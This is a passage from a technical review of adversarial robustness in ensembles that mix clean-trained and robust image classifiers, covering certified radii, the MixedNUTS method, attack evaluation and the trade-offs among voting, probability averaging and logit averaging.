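Here p_y and p_j are the smoothed model's probabilities for the correct class and the runner-up. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the smoothed model alone has a certified radius of 0.64. A clean share of 20% lowers it to 0.29. The general Lipschitz formula gives 0.25 and 0.17 for these cases. The tighter formula therefore gives a larger radius in both cases, but the relative loss from mixing is also larger.

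On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues mixed heavily smoothed models with a clean-trained network that had 98.5% clean accuracy. They compared each mixture with a less heavily smoothed model, choosing w so that both had the same clean accuracy. Under the general formula, the mixture certified more pictures at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under the tighter formula, the smoothed model alone certified more pictures than the mixture. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed models often give correct answers with low confidence at large radii, which leaves little margin to offset a clean-trained model. The mixture's apparent advantage at large radii may therefore have come largely from the looseness of the general formula.

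Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, extend the Lipschitz radius to mixtures of experts, networks in which a router sets the weight of each subnetwork for each picture. A perturbation can change these weights as well as the subnetworks' outputs, so the router's sensitivity adds to the denominator and shrinks the radius. They conclude that the best way to enlarge the radius is to increase the robust model's margin, because increasing w lowers clean accuracy and their robust training has already reduced the Lipschitz constants.

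### Is the limit too cautious?

This limit can't be improved without further assumptions. If some perturbation brings the robust part's margin below c/w, a clean-trained part that assigns probability 1 to the runner-up class makes the mixture wrong. The lemma's assumptions allow such a model.

A particular clean-trained model may do less harm, because the worst case occurs only when it favours the wrong class that the robust part ranks second. Suppose that, under attack, the robust part gives the correct class, "cat", 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "frog" 0.2, and the clean-trained part has 20% of the weight. The margin of "cat" over "dog" is 0.2, below the required 0.25. If the clean-trained part gives "dog" a probability of 1, the mixture gives "dog" 0.44 and "cat" 0.40, and is wrong. If it gives "frog" a probability of 1, the mixture gives "frog" only 0.36 and is right. This is weak protection, because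 a white-box attacker can choose which wrong class to target.

The limit is looser when no single perturbation can fool both parts. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a condition under which no small perturbation lowers every member's confidence at once, and rates an ensemble by the share of perturbation directions that lower them all. For two models whose gradients form an angle of θ degrees, that share is (180 − θ)/360, which is 50% for identical gradients, 25% for gradients at right angles and zero only for exactly opposite ones. Two networks that have learned to recognise the same objects are unlikely to have exactly opposite gradients.

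Having the two models' attack directions at right angles offers little protection when one model is much easier to fool than the other. Suppose an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 uses 0.21 on the clean-trained model, the average size of the perturbation that fooled one of He and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks. If the best direction against the robust model is at right angles to this perturbation, the attacker can still use √(0.5² − 0.21²) ≈ 0.45 against the robust model, or 91% of the full budget. Making the clean-trained model highly confident in a wrong class would take a somewhat larger perturbation, but would still leave almost the full budget for the robust model.

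Knowing the clean-trained part's Lipschitz constants could also improve the guarantee. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) bounds an ensemble's constant by the weighted sum of its members' constants, and concludes that robustness alone would favour giving all the weight to the member with the smallest constant. It also states that an ensemble's constant can at best equal the smallest among its members. That is true of the weighted sum, but the actual constant of an average can be smaller than any member's, as with two linear models whose weight vectors are at right angles.

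Applying the weighted sum to a mixture gives a second certified radius:

r = (c · m_clean + w · m_robust) / (c · S_clean + w · S_robust)

Here m_clean and m_robust are the two models' margins on the clean picture, and each S is the sum of the two relevant Lipschitz constants. If m_clean is 1, m_robust is 0.8 and the clean share is 20%, this radius is larger than the earlier one only when S_clean is less than about 3.6 times S_robust. Clean-trained models are probably far more sensitive than that, so the second formula is more likely to be useful for weakly adapted models.

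Experiments also suggest that the limit isn't very loose against a white-box attacker. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks on one part of their mixture barely affect the other. With w = 0.7 on CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 79.47% accuracy when they ran 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 (ℓ∞) on the robust part alone. But under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size, perturbations computed on the clean-trained part alone cut the mixture's accuracy to 14.34%, while those computed on the whole mixture cut it only to 33.64%. The attack on the whole mixture must have missed adversarial examples, so these results don't rule out both parts failing together.

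Bai and colleagues tested this more directly with two ResNet-18 networks, one clean-trained and one robust. They ran 20 steps of PGD on mixtures with different weights and measured each network's accuracy on the perturbed pictures. The clean-trained network did better than the robust one only if its weight in the attacked mixture was below about 0.3%, because at any larger weight the attack found perturbations that harmed it more. The mixture's own accuracy under white-box PGD was near zero for small w and rose quickly to more than 30% around w = 0.5, above which the lemma can begin to guarantee correct answers.

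## What do mixtures of clean-trained and robust models score in experiments?

The mixing lemma shows how much weight a clean-trained model can have before it endangers the answers that the robust model gets right under attack. The value of including it depends on how many of the robust model's mistakes on clean pictures it can correct. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues report that mixing raised clean accuracy by two to eight points on three benchmarks and lowered robust accuracy by about one. They adjusted the robust model's confidence before averaging, and a plain average did much worse.

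### Why mixing can work

As the last section explained, a clean-trained model with a 20% share can overturn the robust model's answer only when the robust margin is below 0.25. The table shows four made-up pictures of a cat. The clean-trained model is certain of its answer on all four, but gets only the clean ones right.

| Picture | Robust model: cat, dog | Clean-trained model | Average: cat, dog | Result |
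|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, robust model hesitant | 0.40, 0.50 | cat | 0.52, 0.40 | right |
| Attacked, robust model confident | 0.65, 0.25 | dog | 0.52, 0.40 | right |
| Clean, robust model confident | 0.15, 0.80 | cat | 0.32, 0.64 | wrong |
| Attacked, robust model hesitant | 0.50, 0.40 | dog | 0.40, 0.52 | wrong |

Mixing the models helps if most of the pictures that matter are like those in the first two rows, where the robust model has low confidence when it is wrong and high confidence when it is right.

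Bai and colleagues found that all the robust models they tested, which differed in design, training method and training data, had larger margins on correct answers than on wrong ones, with or without an attack. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the typical mistake had a tiny margin, so the model had nearly chosen another class. The robust CIFAR-100 model in their main experiment was typically more confident in its correct answers under AutoAttack than in its mistakes on clean pictures, which is the comparison that matters for mixing. These comparisons use medians, though, and the two groups overlap.

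Clean-trained models show the opposite pattern. The clean-trained CIFAR-100 network was more confident when it misclassified attacked images than when it correctly classified clean ones, so its confidence does not indicate when an ensemble should rely on its predictions.

The pattern wasn't noticeably stronger in models with higher robust accuracy, so the most robust model isn't necessarily the best one to mix with a clean-trained model. Suppose model A is right on 70% of attacked pictures but has a margin of at least 0.25 on only 50%, while model B is right on 66% and has that margin on 60%. With a clean share of 20%, the lemma guarantees robustness on 60% of pictures for a mixture with B and 50% for a mixture with A. Bai and colleagues recommend comparing models this way when one has higher robust accuracy and the other has larger margins.

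### Which member does an attack hit?

In the experiment with two ResNet-18 networks from the last section, Bai and colleagues found that attacks on the mixture hurt the clean-trained network more than the robust one until w reached 0.9967, when the robust network had about 300 times as much weight as the clean-trained one. For attacks to do more damage to the clean-trained network when it has so little weight, each small change to the picture must affect that network far more, presumably because its probabilities change much more steeply.

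This is a problem for studies that test mixtures with transfer attacks. A perturbation computed on the robust model alone corresponds to w = 1, beyond the crossover, and Bai and colleagues found that such perturbations have little effect on the clean-trained network's accuracy. When the whole mixture is tested on them, the clean-trained network will therefore often correct the robust model's errors, although an attacker who had taken it into account could easily have fooled it too. Zhang and colleagues' mixture, for example, looked far more robust when they attacked only its robust part.

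Results for attacks computed on the clean-trained model alone are harder to interpret. These attacks worked very well against Zhang and colleagues' mixture, in which the clean-trained model had 30% of the weight, but Mądry and colleagues' robust network lost barely a percentage point of accuracy to perturbations from a clean-trained copy. If the clean-trained model has little weight in a mixture, such an attack may fool that model completely without changing the mixture's answer.

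An evaluator can guard against both errors by computing perturbations on several mixtures with different weights and counting a picture as robust only if none of the perturbations fools the real ensemble. This matters most when the clean-trained model has very little weight in the real ensemble, because an attack that uses the real weights may then not target that model.

### How MixedNUTS works

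MixedNUTS combines one clean-trained and one robust model without retraining either. It changes both models' outputs and then averages the probabilities.

Rounding the clean-trained model's probabilities to 0 or 1, as in the last section, gives the model the same influence whether it is right on a clean picture or fooled by an attack. Bai and colleagues compared mixtures with and without rounding on 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, weighting the two models so that clean accuracy was 82.8% in both cases. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.6% with rounding and 41.3% without it, a difference of three pictures, so rounding may not matter much.

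The robust model's logits go through a longer transformation with three adjustable numbers: a shift b, an exponent k and a scale s. (The paper calls the first two c and p.) MixedNUTS first standardises the logits for each picture, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Then it computes

u = GELU(standardised logit + b)

new logit = s · |u|^k · sign(u)

GELU multiplies its input by the normal distribution function Φ of that input. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings most negative values close to zero. The exponent then shrinks values below 1 and enlarges values above 1.

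For CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues ended up with b = −2.14, k = 3.57 and s = 0.612. With these settings the transformation works out as follows:

| Standardised logit | New logit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 25.9 |

The transformation nearly eliminates a logit lead of 3 over 2 but widens a lead of 5 over 4 to 21. Suppose the robust model gives its top class a standardised logit of 3, the runner-up 2, and the other 98 classes less than that. After the transformation, its probability margin is about 0.002. If the top two logits are 4 and 3 instead, the margin is about 0.60. On CIFAR-100 the robust model's weight is 0.986, so the clean-trained model can overturn answers with margins below 0.014/0.986 ≈ 0.014, which includes the first case but not the second.

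The clean share is only 1.4% on CIFAR-100, 0.3% on ImageNet (a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes), and 0.1% on CIFAR-10. Even 0.1% is enough to overturn the robust model's least confident answers, because the transformation has pushed their margins almost to zero. A clean share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the margins it has to overcome, and comparing the clean shares of two different mixtures can be misleading.

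The transformation hardly ever changes the robust model's own predictions. It lowered clean accuracy from 93.27% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and did not change it on the other two benchmarks.

### Choosing the settings

The search for b, k and s starts from two groups of pictures: clean pictures that the robust model gets wrong, and attacked pictures that it gets right. Bai and colleagues try eight values for each setting, 512 combinations in all. For each combination they

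1. compute the transformed margins of the attacked pictures;
2. find the margin q that protects a chosen fraction of these pictures, and set the weight from it as in the last section;
3. count the clean mistakes with a margin of at least q, which the clean-trained model can't correct.

They keep the combination with the fewest such mistakes. The chosen fraction was 98.5% for both CIFAR benchmarks and 99% for ImageNet. The attack is slow but has to run only once, and the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The search doesn't use the clean-trained model, so one can replace that model later without repeating it. Using 300 pictures instead of 1,000 gave nearly the same mixture on CIFAR-100. With only 100 pictures, the result shifted towards clean accuracy (85.1% clean and 39.5% under attack, compared with 82.8% and 41.6%).

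Running the attack only once, on the original robust model, is an approximation because the worst perturbation for that model isn't always the worst for the transformed one. The search estimated that 50% of the robust model's clean mistakes on CIFAR-100 would be too confident to correct. When Bai and colleagues attacked the transformed model instead and recalculated the threshold, this figure rose to 66.7%. The true margins under attack are evidently smaller than the search estimated, so protecting 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers would have required giving the clean model a smaller share of the mixture.

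### Attacking the mixture

A predicted class rounded to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, and the flat part of GELU has almost none. A standard attack on MixedNUTS would therefore run into the masking problems described earlier. Bai and colleagues computed the gradients on a smooth copy instead, which averages three sets of probabilities:

(1 − w′) · p(clean-trained) + w′ · [ 0.9 · p(robust) + 0.1 · p(robust, transformed) ]

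The first two sets are the models' original probabilities, and w′ is a separate weight chosen to suit them. AutoAttack's gradient-based parts use gradients of the logarithm of this average, but an attack counts as successful only if it makes the real mixture misclassify the input. Square Attack queries the real mixture directly.

The separate weight may matter. If the copy had used the real clean share of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the attack might have failed to target the clean-trained model, as PGD did in the experiment with two ResNet-18s when that model's weight was below 0.33%.

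Bai and colleagues also tested a copy that uses only the transformed probabilities for the robust part. Measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 was then 42.97%, and Square Attack succeeded on 12 pictures where the gradient-based attacks had failed, a clear sign of masking. When the copy also used the original probabilities, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack succeeded on no others. The robust model alone has 42.67%, so the weaker attack would have made it seem that adding a clean-trained model increased robustness.

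A second version of the attack took the loss from the real mixture and only the gradient from the copy. Accuracy under this version was 70.08% on CIFAR-10, 41.91% on CIFAR-100 and 58.62% on ImageNet. All three are slightly higher than under the first version, whose results Bai and colleagues use as their main figures.

The copy still averages probabilities, so a very confident clean-trained model may contribute almost nothing to the copy's gradient, and an attack on the members' logits might lower accuracy further. Any further drop is limited because the clean-trained model can overturn a correct answer only where the robust margin falls below the threshold. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the search was meant to leave just 1.5% of the robust model's correct answers exposed in this way, or about 0.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. The real share is probably larger because of the shortcut in the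 search, but even five times as many exposed answers would lower accuracy by only about three points. A much larger drop would probably mean that the robust model itself was less robust than the AutoAttack results indicated.

### The results

The robust models in the main experiment were the most robust on the public leaderboard RobustBench at the time. The leaderboard usually limits ℓ∞ perturbations to 8/255 for the CIFAR benchmarks and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the scores below presumably use the same limits. The clean-trained models were large networks trained on extra data.

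| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adapted AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-trained | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| | Mixture | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean-trained | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| | Mixture | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Clean-trained | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | Mixture | 81.48% | 58.50% |

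(The adaptation applies to the mixtures. The single models faced ordinary AutoAttack.)

The mixtures gain clean accuracy and lose a little robustness. The trade is best on CIFAR-100, where they gain 7.86 points and lose 0.87. They gain 2.56 points and lose 1.06 on ImageNet, and gain 1.92 and lose 1.36 on CIFAR-10. The size of the gain depends partly on how far apart the two original models were in clean accuracy. That gap was 16 points on CIFAR-100 but only about 7 on ImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10, and the mixtures closed between 35% and 49% of it.

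If a fraction a of all CIFAR-10 pictures is attacked at the full budget, the mixture gains 1.92 · (1 − a) points and loses 1.36 · a, so it is more accurate overall than the robust model alone when fewer than 59% of pictures are attacked. The break-even point is 71% on ImageNet and 90% on CIFAR-100. Most systems would see far fewer attacks than that, but a defender who cares mainly about the attacked pictures would do better with the robust model alone.

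The mixtures lost slightly more robustness than planned. They kept 98.1%, 98.0% and 98.2% of the robust models' accuracy under attack, compared with targets of 98.5%, 98.5% and 99%. The shortcut in the search could explain this, since it makes the margins look larger than they are.

On CIFAR-100, the robust model misclassified about 25% of clean pictures. If half of those mistakes were made with low enough confidence to be corrected, as estimated in the search, the clean-trained model could have added about 12 points of accuracy. It added nearly 8. It presumably misclassified many of the remaining correctable pictures too, since different models often get the same pictures wrong.

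### Where the gain comes from

Bai and colleagues compared mixtures with and without the MixedNUTS transformation on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images. A plain average of the two models' probabilities did much worse than MixedNUTS.

| Mixture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 77.6% | 39.9% |
| GELU only | 77.9% | 40.4% |
| Full transformation | 82.8% | 41.6% |

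The robust model alone had about 75% accuracy on clean images and 43% under attack. The plain mixture therefore gained two or three points on clean images and lost about three under attack, which hardly justifies running a second network. These results are for one mixing weight, and others would give a different balance. Still, most of the benefit on CIFAR-100 seems to come from reshaping the robust model's confidence, and GELU alone achieves little of it.

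Liu and Zhao also got a poor trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack when they combined the features of a clean-trained network and a robust one. But their networks had no extra training data, whereas the clean-trained models in MixedNUTS had learned from large additional image collections. Some of MixedNUTS's gain must come from this extra data. Bai and colleagues count this as an advantage of mixing, because very accurate clean-trained models are easy to find and it is hard to give a robust model the same benefit.

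In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, Bai and colleagues trained four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which has a setting for how strongly training favours robustness. At 0 the network is clean-trained, and at 6 it is as robust as TRADES usually makes it. They mixed these two networks and compared the mixtures with the other two, which were trained at the intermediate settings of 0.1 and 0.3. On 1,000 pictures, the mixtures had a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than the single networks, and transformed mixtures had the best balance of all.

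The mixtures were also larger than the networks they were compared with. Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network of the same size as the mixture, and it was no better than the smaller one. But they kept the original training schedule, which probably didn't suit the larger network, so this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the mixture needed 25% more computation per image than the robust model alone. On ImageNet, where the two models are about the same size, it needed twice as much.

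### Perturbations larger than the training budget

The robust models in MixedNUTS came from a leaderboard with fixed budgets, and their developers presumably trained them for those budgets. The results therefore don't show how a clean-trained model would affect a weakly adapted robust model under a strong perturbation. One could rerun the search with a larger ε_test, but the margins under attack would be smaller, so protecting the same fraction of the robust model's correct answers would require giving the clean-trained model less weight. Keeping the old weight would leave more of those answers exposed.

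Bai and colleagues mention a result from another group that comes closer. That group tested its mixed classifier against a different kind of attack from those used in training, and found it more robust than any other model in the comparison, including its own robust member. This is surprising, since the lemma guarantees at best that a mixture keeps its robust member's correct answers. Perhaps the clean-trained model still classified some pictures correctly where the unfamiliar attack had mainly fooled the robust one. Bai and colleagues don't say in their summary whether the attacks had larger budgets or only a different form, so the result is at most a hint about strong perturbations.

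More direct evidence about single models comes from a different kind of system, the multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures. It has a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features, and a language model that writes an answer based on them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put different encoders into LLaVA, an openly available system, and attacked the whole system.

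The experiments used two white-box attacks in the ℓ∞ norm. The first was 100 steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. The second ran APGD with several acceptable answers as targets in turn, then attacked the surviving pictures again with more precise arithmetic. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions, with 500 pictures from each.

| Vision encoder | Clean | APGD at 4/255 | APGD at 8/255 | Stronger attack at 8/255 |
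|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, clean-trained | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE, ε_train = 4/255 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G, ε_train = 4/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

FARE and AdvXL-G are weakly adapted at 8/255. When the budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255, FARE loses five points of accuracy under APGD and AdvXL-G loses eight. Both drops are much smaller than that of Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network. The choice of attack matters as much as the budget. At 8/255, the two models are less than two points apart under APGD but more than eight points apart under the stronger attack.

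Adding a clean-trained encoder to such a system would be riskier than adding a clean-trained classifier to an average of probabilities. Unlike probabilities, features have no upper limit, so if a language model received features from both encoders, an attack on the clean-trained one could influence the answer to any degree.

Training the rest of the system to cope with this may be difficult. Malik and colleagues kept the clean-trained CLIP encoder fixed and trained the later parts of LLaVA on pictures perturbed by up to 4/255. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 54.6% to 36.6%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at about zero. But the later parts received features only from that encoder. If they also received features from a robust encoder, they might learn to rely more on those, as the last layer of Saligrama and Leclerc's composite could.

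A mixture would also have less to gain with AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained on perturbed pictures and their captions at a very large scale and is only 2.7 points behind CLIP on clean pictures. If the mixture closed the same share of that gap as MixedNUTS did on its three benchmarks, it would gain about one point.

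## Which aggregation rule holds up best under strong perturbations?

MixedNUTS and most of the other mixtures so far average probabilities. Voting or averaging logits can give a different answer with the same models and the same picture. Which rule does better depends largely on whether an attack makes a few members very wrong or many members slightly wrong.

### The same outputs under three rules

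In this example, an ensemble has three equally weighted members and three classes, A, B and C. The correct class is A. In cases 1 and 2, an attack has completely fooled a clean-trained member, but two robust members still predict A. In case 3, all three members are robust, and the attack has narrowly fooled two of them.

| Case | Member 1 (A, B, C) | Members 2 and 3 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 each |
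| 2 | 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 each |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 each |

Only the gaps between logits matter when averaging them, and the gap between two classes' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The fooled member's logit for B is therefore ln(0.998/0.001) ≈ 6.9 higher than its logit for A. Each robust member's logit for A is higher than its logit for B, by ln(0.55/0.30) ≈ 0.6 in case 1 and by about 1.7 in case 2.

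| Case | Votes for A and B | Average probability of A and B | Average logit lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 (right) | 0.37 and 0.53 (wrong) | −1.90 (wrong) |
| 2 | 2 and 1 (right) | 0.53 and 0.43 (right) | −1.19 (wrong) |
| 3 | 1 and 2 (wrong) | 0.55 and 0.37 (right) | +0.47 (right) |

Voting limits the effect of a few confident errors because every member's vote counts equally, regardless of confidence. Averaging can still give the right answer when many members are wrong with low confidence, since one confident, correct member can outweigh two that are barely wrong.

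Logit averaging is the most vulnerable to a single bad member. It picks the class with the largest product of the members' probabilities, so one probability close to zero can rule out the correct class. In case 2, logit averaging would need five robust members, each as confident as the two already there, to outweigh the fooled member. If the attack widened the fooled member's logit gap from 6.9 to 20, it would need twelve. Probability averaging needs only two at either gap, because a probability can't go above 1.

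The example keeps the members' outputs fixed, but a white-box attacker chooses the perturbation to suit the rule. If the members vote, the attacker can push a bare majority just over the decision boundary and ignore the rest. If their outputs are averaged, the attacker benefits from making the most easily fooled member as confident as possible in a wrong class. The attack therefore tends to produce the errors that each rule handles worst, so the example alone isn't enough to rank the rules.

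With two classes and three members, a majority vote is at least as robust as a probability average if the attacker can always make the one clean-trained member certain of the wrong class. This holds whatever the attacker does to the two robust members. The average is right only if their margins add up to more than 1. Neither margin can exceed 1, so both must be positive, and then the vote is right too. The result doesn't extend to four robust members and one clean-trained member. If the robust margins are 0.8, 0.8, −0.1 and −0.1, the average is right but the vote is wrong by three to two.

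Voting also loses much of the benefit of including a clean-trained model. Suppose that on a clean picture of class A, both robust models give probabilities of (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) for classes A, B and C, while the clean-trained model gives (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). Averaging gives 0.60 for A and 0.33 for B, which corrects the robust models' mistake, but voting returns B. On clean and attacked pictures alike, a single clean-trained model can decide the vote when the two robust models choose different classes, but not when they choose the same one.

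### Logits or probabilities?

Bai and colleagues compared the two averages on a mixture of a clean-trained and an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They varied the weights, attacked each mixture with ten steps of PGD, and plotted accuracy under attack against clean accuracy. Averaging probabilities gave the better trade-off. They also tried adjusting the weights by the size of the models' gradients, on the theory that a model with steep gradients is less trustworthy, but constant weights did best. The result was the same with other architectures, other robust training methods and other attack budgets.

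The lead of probability averaging over logit averaging may be exaggerated, because the attack may have been less effective against probability averages. It used only ten steps of PGD, and a saturated softmax can mask the clean-trained model's gradient when the ensemble averages probabilities. Averaging logits avoids this softmax. There is still reason to expect a real advantage, because the mixing lemma requires a limit on how much harm the clean-trained model can do, and logits are unbounded.

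The choice of aggregation rule mattered much less in the four-member ensemble that Grefenstette and colleagues trained jointly. Averaging probabilities gave 87.6% clean accuracy and 49.7% accuracy under the same long PGD attack as before, at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Averaging logits gave 86.4% and 48.7%.

They made the comparison to check for gradient masking. To get around the softmax in the probability average, they computed a loss from each member's logits (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit) and attacked the mean of the four losses. This worked better than attacking a randomly chosen member at each step, and much better than attacking whichever member had the highest loss. The logit average needed no such workaround, so its 48.7% is the more trustworthy figure. They concluded that the probability average's true accuracy was unlikely to be much lower than that, which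 is reasonable if the two versions fail on mostly the same pictures.

Part of the one-point difference probably arises because the members were trained together using their averaged probabilities. None of them was clean-trained either, so an attack was less likely to push one member's logits far beyond the others'.

### Voting among robust models

The best evidence for voting comes from Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. They combined three CIFAR-10 networks at a time, each adversarially trained by one of several methods, and compared a majority vote with a sum of logits (which picks the same class as an average). Their best voting ensemble had 59.84% robust accuracy. They describe the perturbation budget as 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, but the listed settings use ε = 0.03, about 7.65/255.

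A vote has no gradient, so most of the work went into attacking it. The usual approach was to attack the summed logits and test the resulting perturbations on the vote. Devvrit and colleagues added three others:

- At each step, find the members that are still right, pick the one with the lowest probability for the correct class, and take a small step against it. Stop once the majority is wrong.
- Add up the members' logit losses, of the same kind that Grefenstette and colleagues used, and run PGD on the total.
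- Do the same for only two of the three members, since fooling two is enough, and try every pair.

The step-by-step attack on the weakest member can use any standard attack for its steps, including AutoAttack. For speed, AutoAttack was reduced to its two PGD-based parts, which were given more restarts. On a sample of 1,000 images, the other two parts fooled the ensemble on only one more image.

The table gives results for two of the votes. The first combines three networks trained with TRADES. The second combines one network trained with TRADES, one with MART (a variant of TRADES that accounts for which pictures the network gets wrong) and one with standard adversarial training.

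| Attack on the vote | Three TRADES networks | Three different methods |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the summed logits | 58.85% | 65.22% |
| RayS, which sees only the predicted class | 62.60% | 62.57% |
| PGD on every pair of members | 58.28% | 60.59% |
| FAB on the weakest member | 56.62% | 59.03% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member | 54.90% | 57.32% |

Attacking the summed logits instead of the weakest member overstates the mixed trio's accuracy by almost eight points. The gap is only four points for the three similar networks, presumably because their summed logits better approximate their vote. An evaluation that attacked only the summed logits would have made mixing methods look much more useful than it was.

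Under the strongest attacks on each, the choice between voting and summing logits depended on the members:

| Members | Most robust single network available | Summed logits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 54.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| TRADES, MART and standard training | 54.9% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Best trio from five similarly robust methods | 54.9% | 57.9% | 59.2% |

Summing logits did 1.5 points better when the members were alike, a result that Devvrit and colleagues don't discuss, but more than five points worse when one member was clearly weaker than the rest. On the perturbations that the researchers computed against that sum, the TRADES network still classified 65.5% of pictures correctly and the MART network 66.8%, but the network with standard training classified only 48.8% correctly. Its logits were evidently large enough to move the sum to the wrong class, as the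 fooled member's are in case 2. When the members had similar robustness, the vote's lead shrank to 1.3 points.

That smaller lead of one point might disappear under a slightly better attack on the vote. An attack can follow the exact gradient of summed logits but not of a vote, and changing the attack moved the vote's measured accuracy by up to eight points.

Devvrit and colleagues also didn't test averaging probabilities, which would limit the influence of one member with oversized logits. Their results therefore show that voting can beat summing logits, but not whether it can beat averaging probabilities.

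To find their best trio, they scored all 35 combinations of seven networks using perturbations computed on single networks, counting a picture as safe if at least two of the three members classified it correctly. The scores agreed moderately well with accuracy under direct attack (a rank correlation of about 0.5), and the trio that was most accurate under direct attack always scored in the top three. That trio combined a stronger variant of TRADES (57.6% alone), a second method (54.6%), and the network with standard adversarial training (46.9%). The last was the least robust of the seven, but it apparently helped because it failed on different pictures. The trio beat its best member by only 2.2 points.

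Another of their experiments comes closer to adding weakly trained members. It replaced one of three TRADES networks in a vote with a network whose training favoured robustness less. At the weakest setting, the replacement alone had about 50% accuracy, compared with about 54% for the network it replaced, but the vote's accuracy rose slightly, from 57.14% to 57.55%. These figures are the lowest accuracies under five attacks that were weaker than their version of AutoAttack, which reduced the original trio's accuracy to 54.9%. A rise of 0.4 points under weaker attacks is slim evidence of a benefit, but it suggests that a somewhat less robust third network needn't do much harm.

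### When an attack can't change the vote

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives a condition for the robustness of an ensemble with an odd number k of voters. If more than half of the voters return the same class, and no perturbation within the budget changes any of those answers, the ensemble's answer can't change either, because that class always has more than half the votes. If that class is correct, the ensemble stays correct under every perturbation within the budget.

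The condition requires the same two of the three members to withstand every perturbation of a given picture. It isn't enough for each perturbation to leave some pair of members right. Maloyan also warns that robustness doesn't follow merely from the familiar result that majorities become more accurate as independent voters join.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows how to turn this kind of counting into a certificate when members have different weights. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes, whether or not the members that voted for it are certified. It certifies that answer only if no change in the uncertified members' votes could overturn it. For example, three members that each certify half of all inputs could form a vote that certifies 75%.

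If three members each certify half the inputs, their majority vote can cover at most three quarters. It reaches that maximum if each pair of members certifies a different quarter of the inputs and no member certifies the remaining quarter. If all three members certify the same half, the vote covers only that half. If all three certify one quarter and each also certifies a different quarter alone, the vote covers just 25%. Voting can therefore raise or lower coverage a great deal, even when the members' individual success rates stay the same.

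In an ensemble of three robust models and two clean-trained ones, majority voting is guaranteed to give the right answer if all three robust models are right, however small their margins. With probability averaging, the robust models would need an average margin of 0.67 for the same guarantee. They can't reach that margin if any of them is wrong, so neither rule guarantees the right answer in that case.

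Maloyan used voting to protect language models that grade other models' answers from text designed to manipulate the grade. An attack that succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small model succeeded 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. But the small model was the most vulnerable of the openly available ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of voting from the benefit of using less vulnerable models.

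### Certified ensembles

Researchers can use randomised smoothing to compare aggregation rules without worrying that one of them merely blocks the attack. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers a weighted ensemble, which averages its members' probabilities, and a max-margin ensemble, which returns the answer of whichever member has the largest gap between its top two classes.

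In the worked example, the max-margin rule would follow the fooled clean-trained member in cases 1 and 2, and the confident, correct robust member in case 3. The rule seems a poor choice for any ensemble with a clean-trained member. Yang and colleagues tested ensembles without such a member, since they trained all three networks on noisy pictures before smoothing the combined output.

| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
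|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Max-margin | 53.4% | 29.0% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Weighted | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Weighted, with diversity training | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |

The two rules were never more than one point apart on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Yang and colleagues call the gain over a single network usually negligible. This understates the six-point gain in the table at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, but it fits most of their other results.

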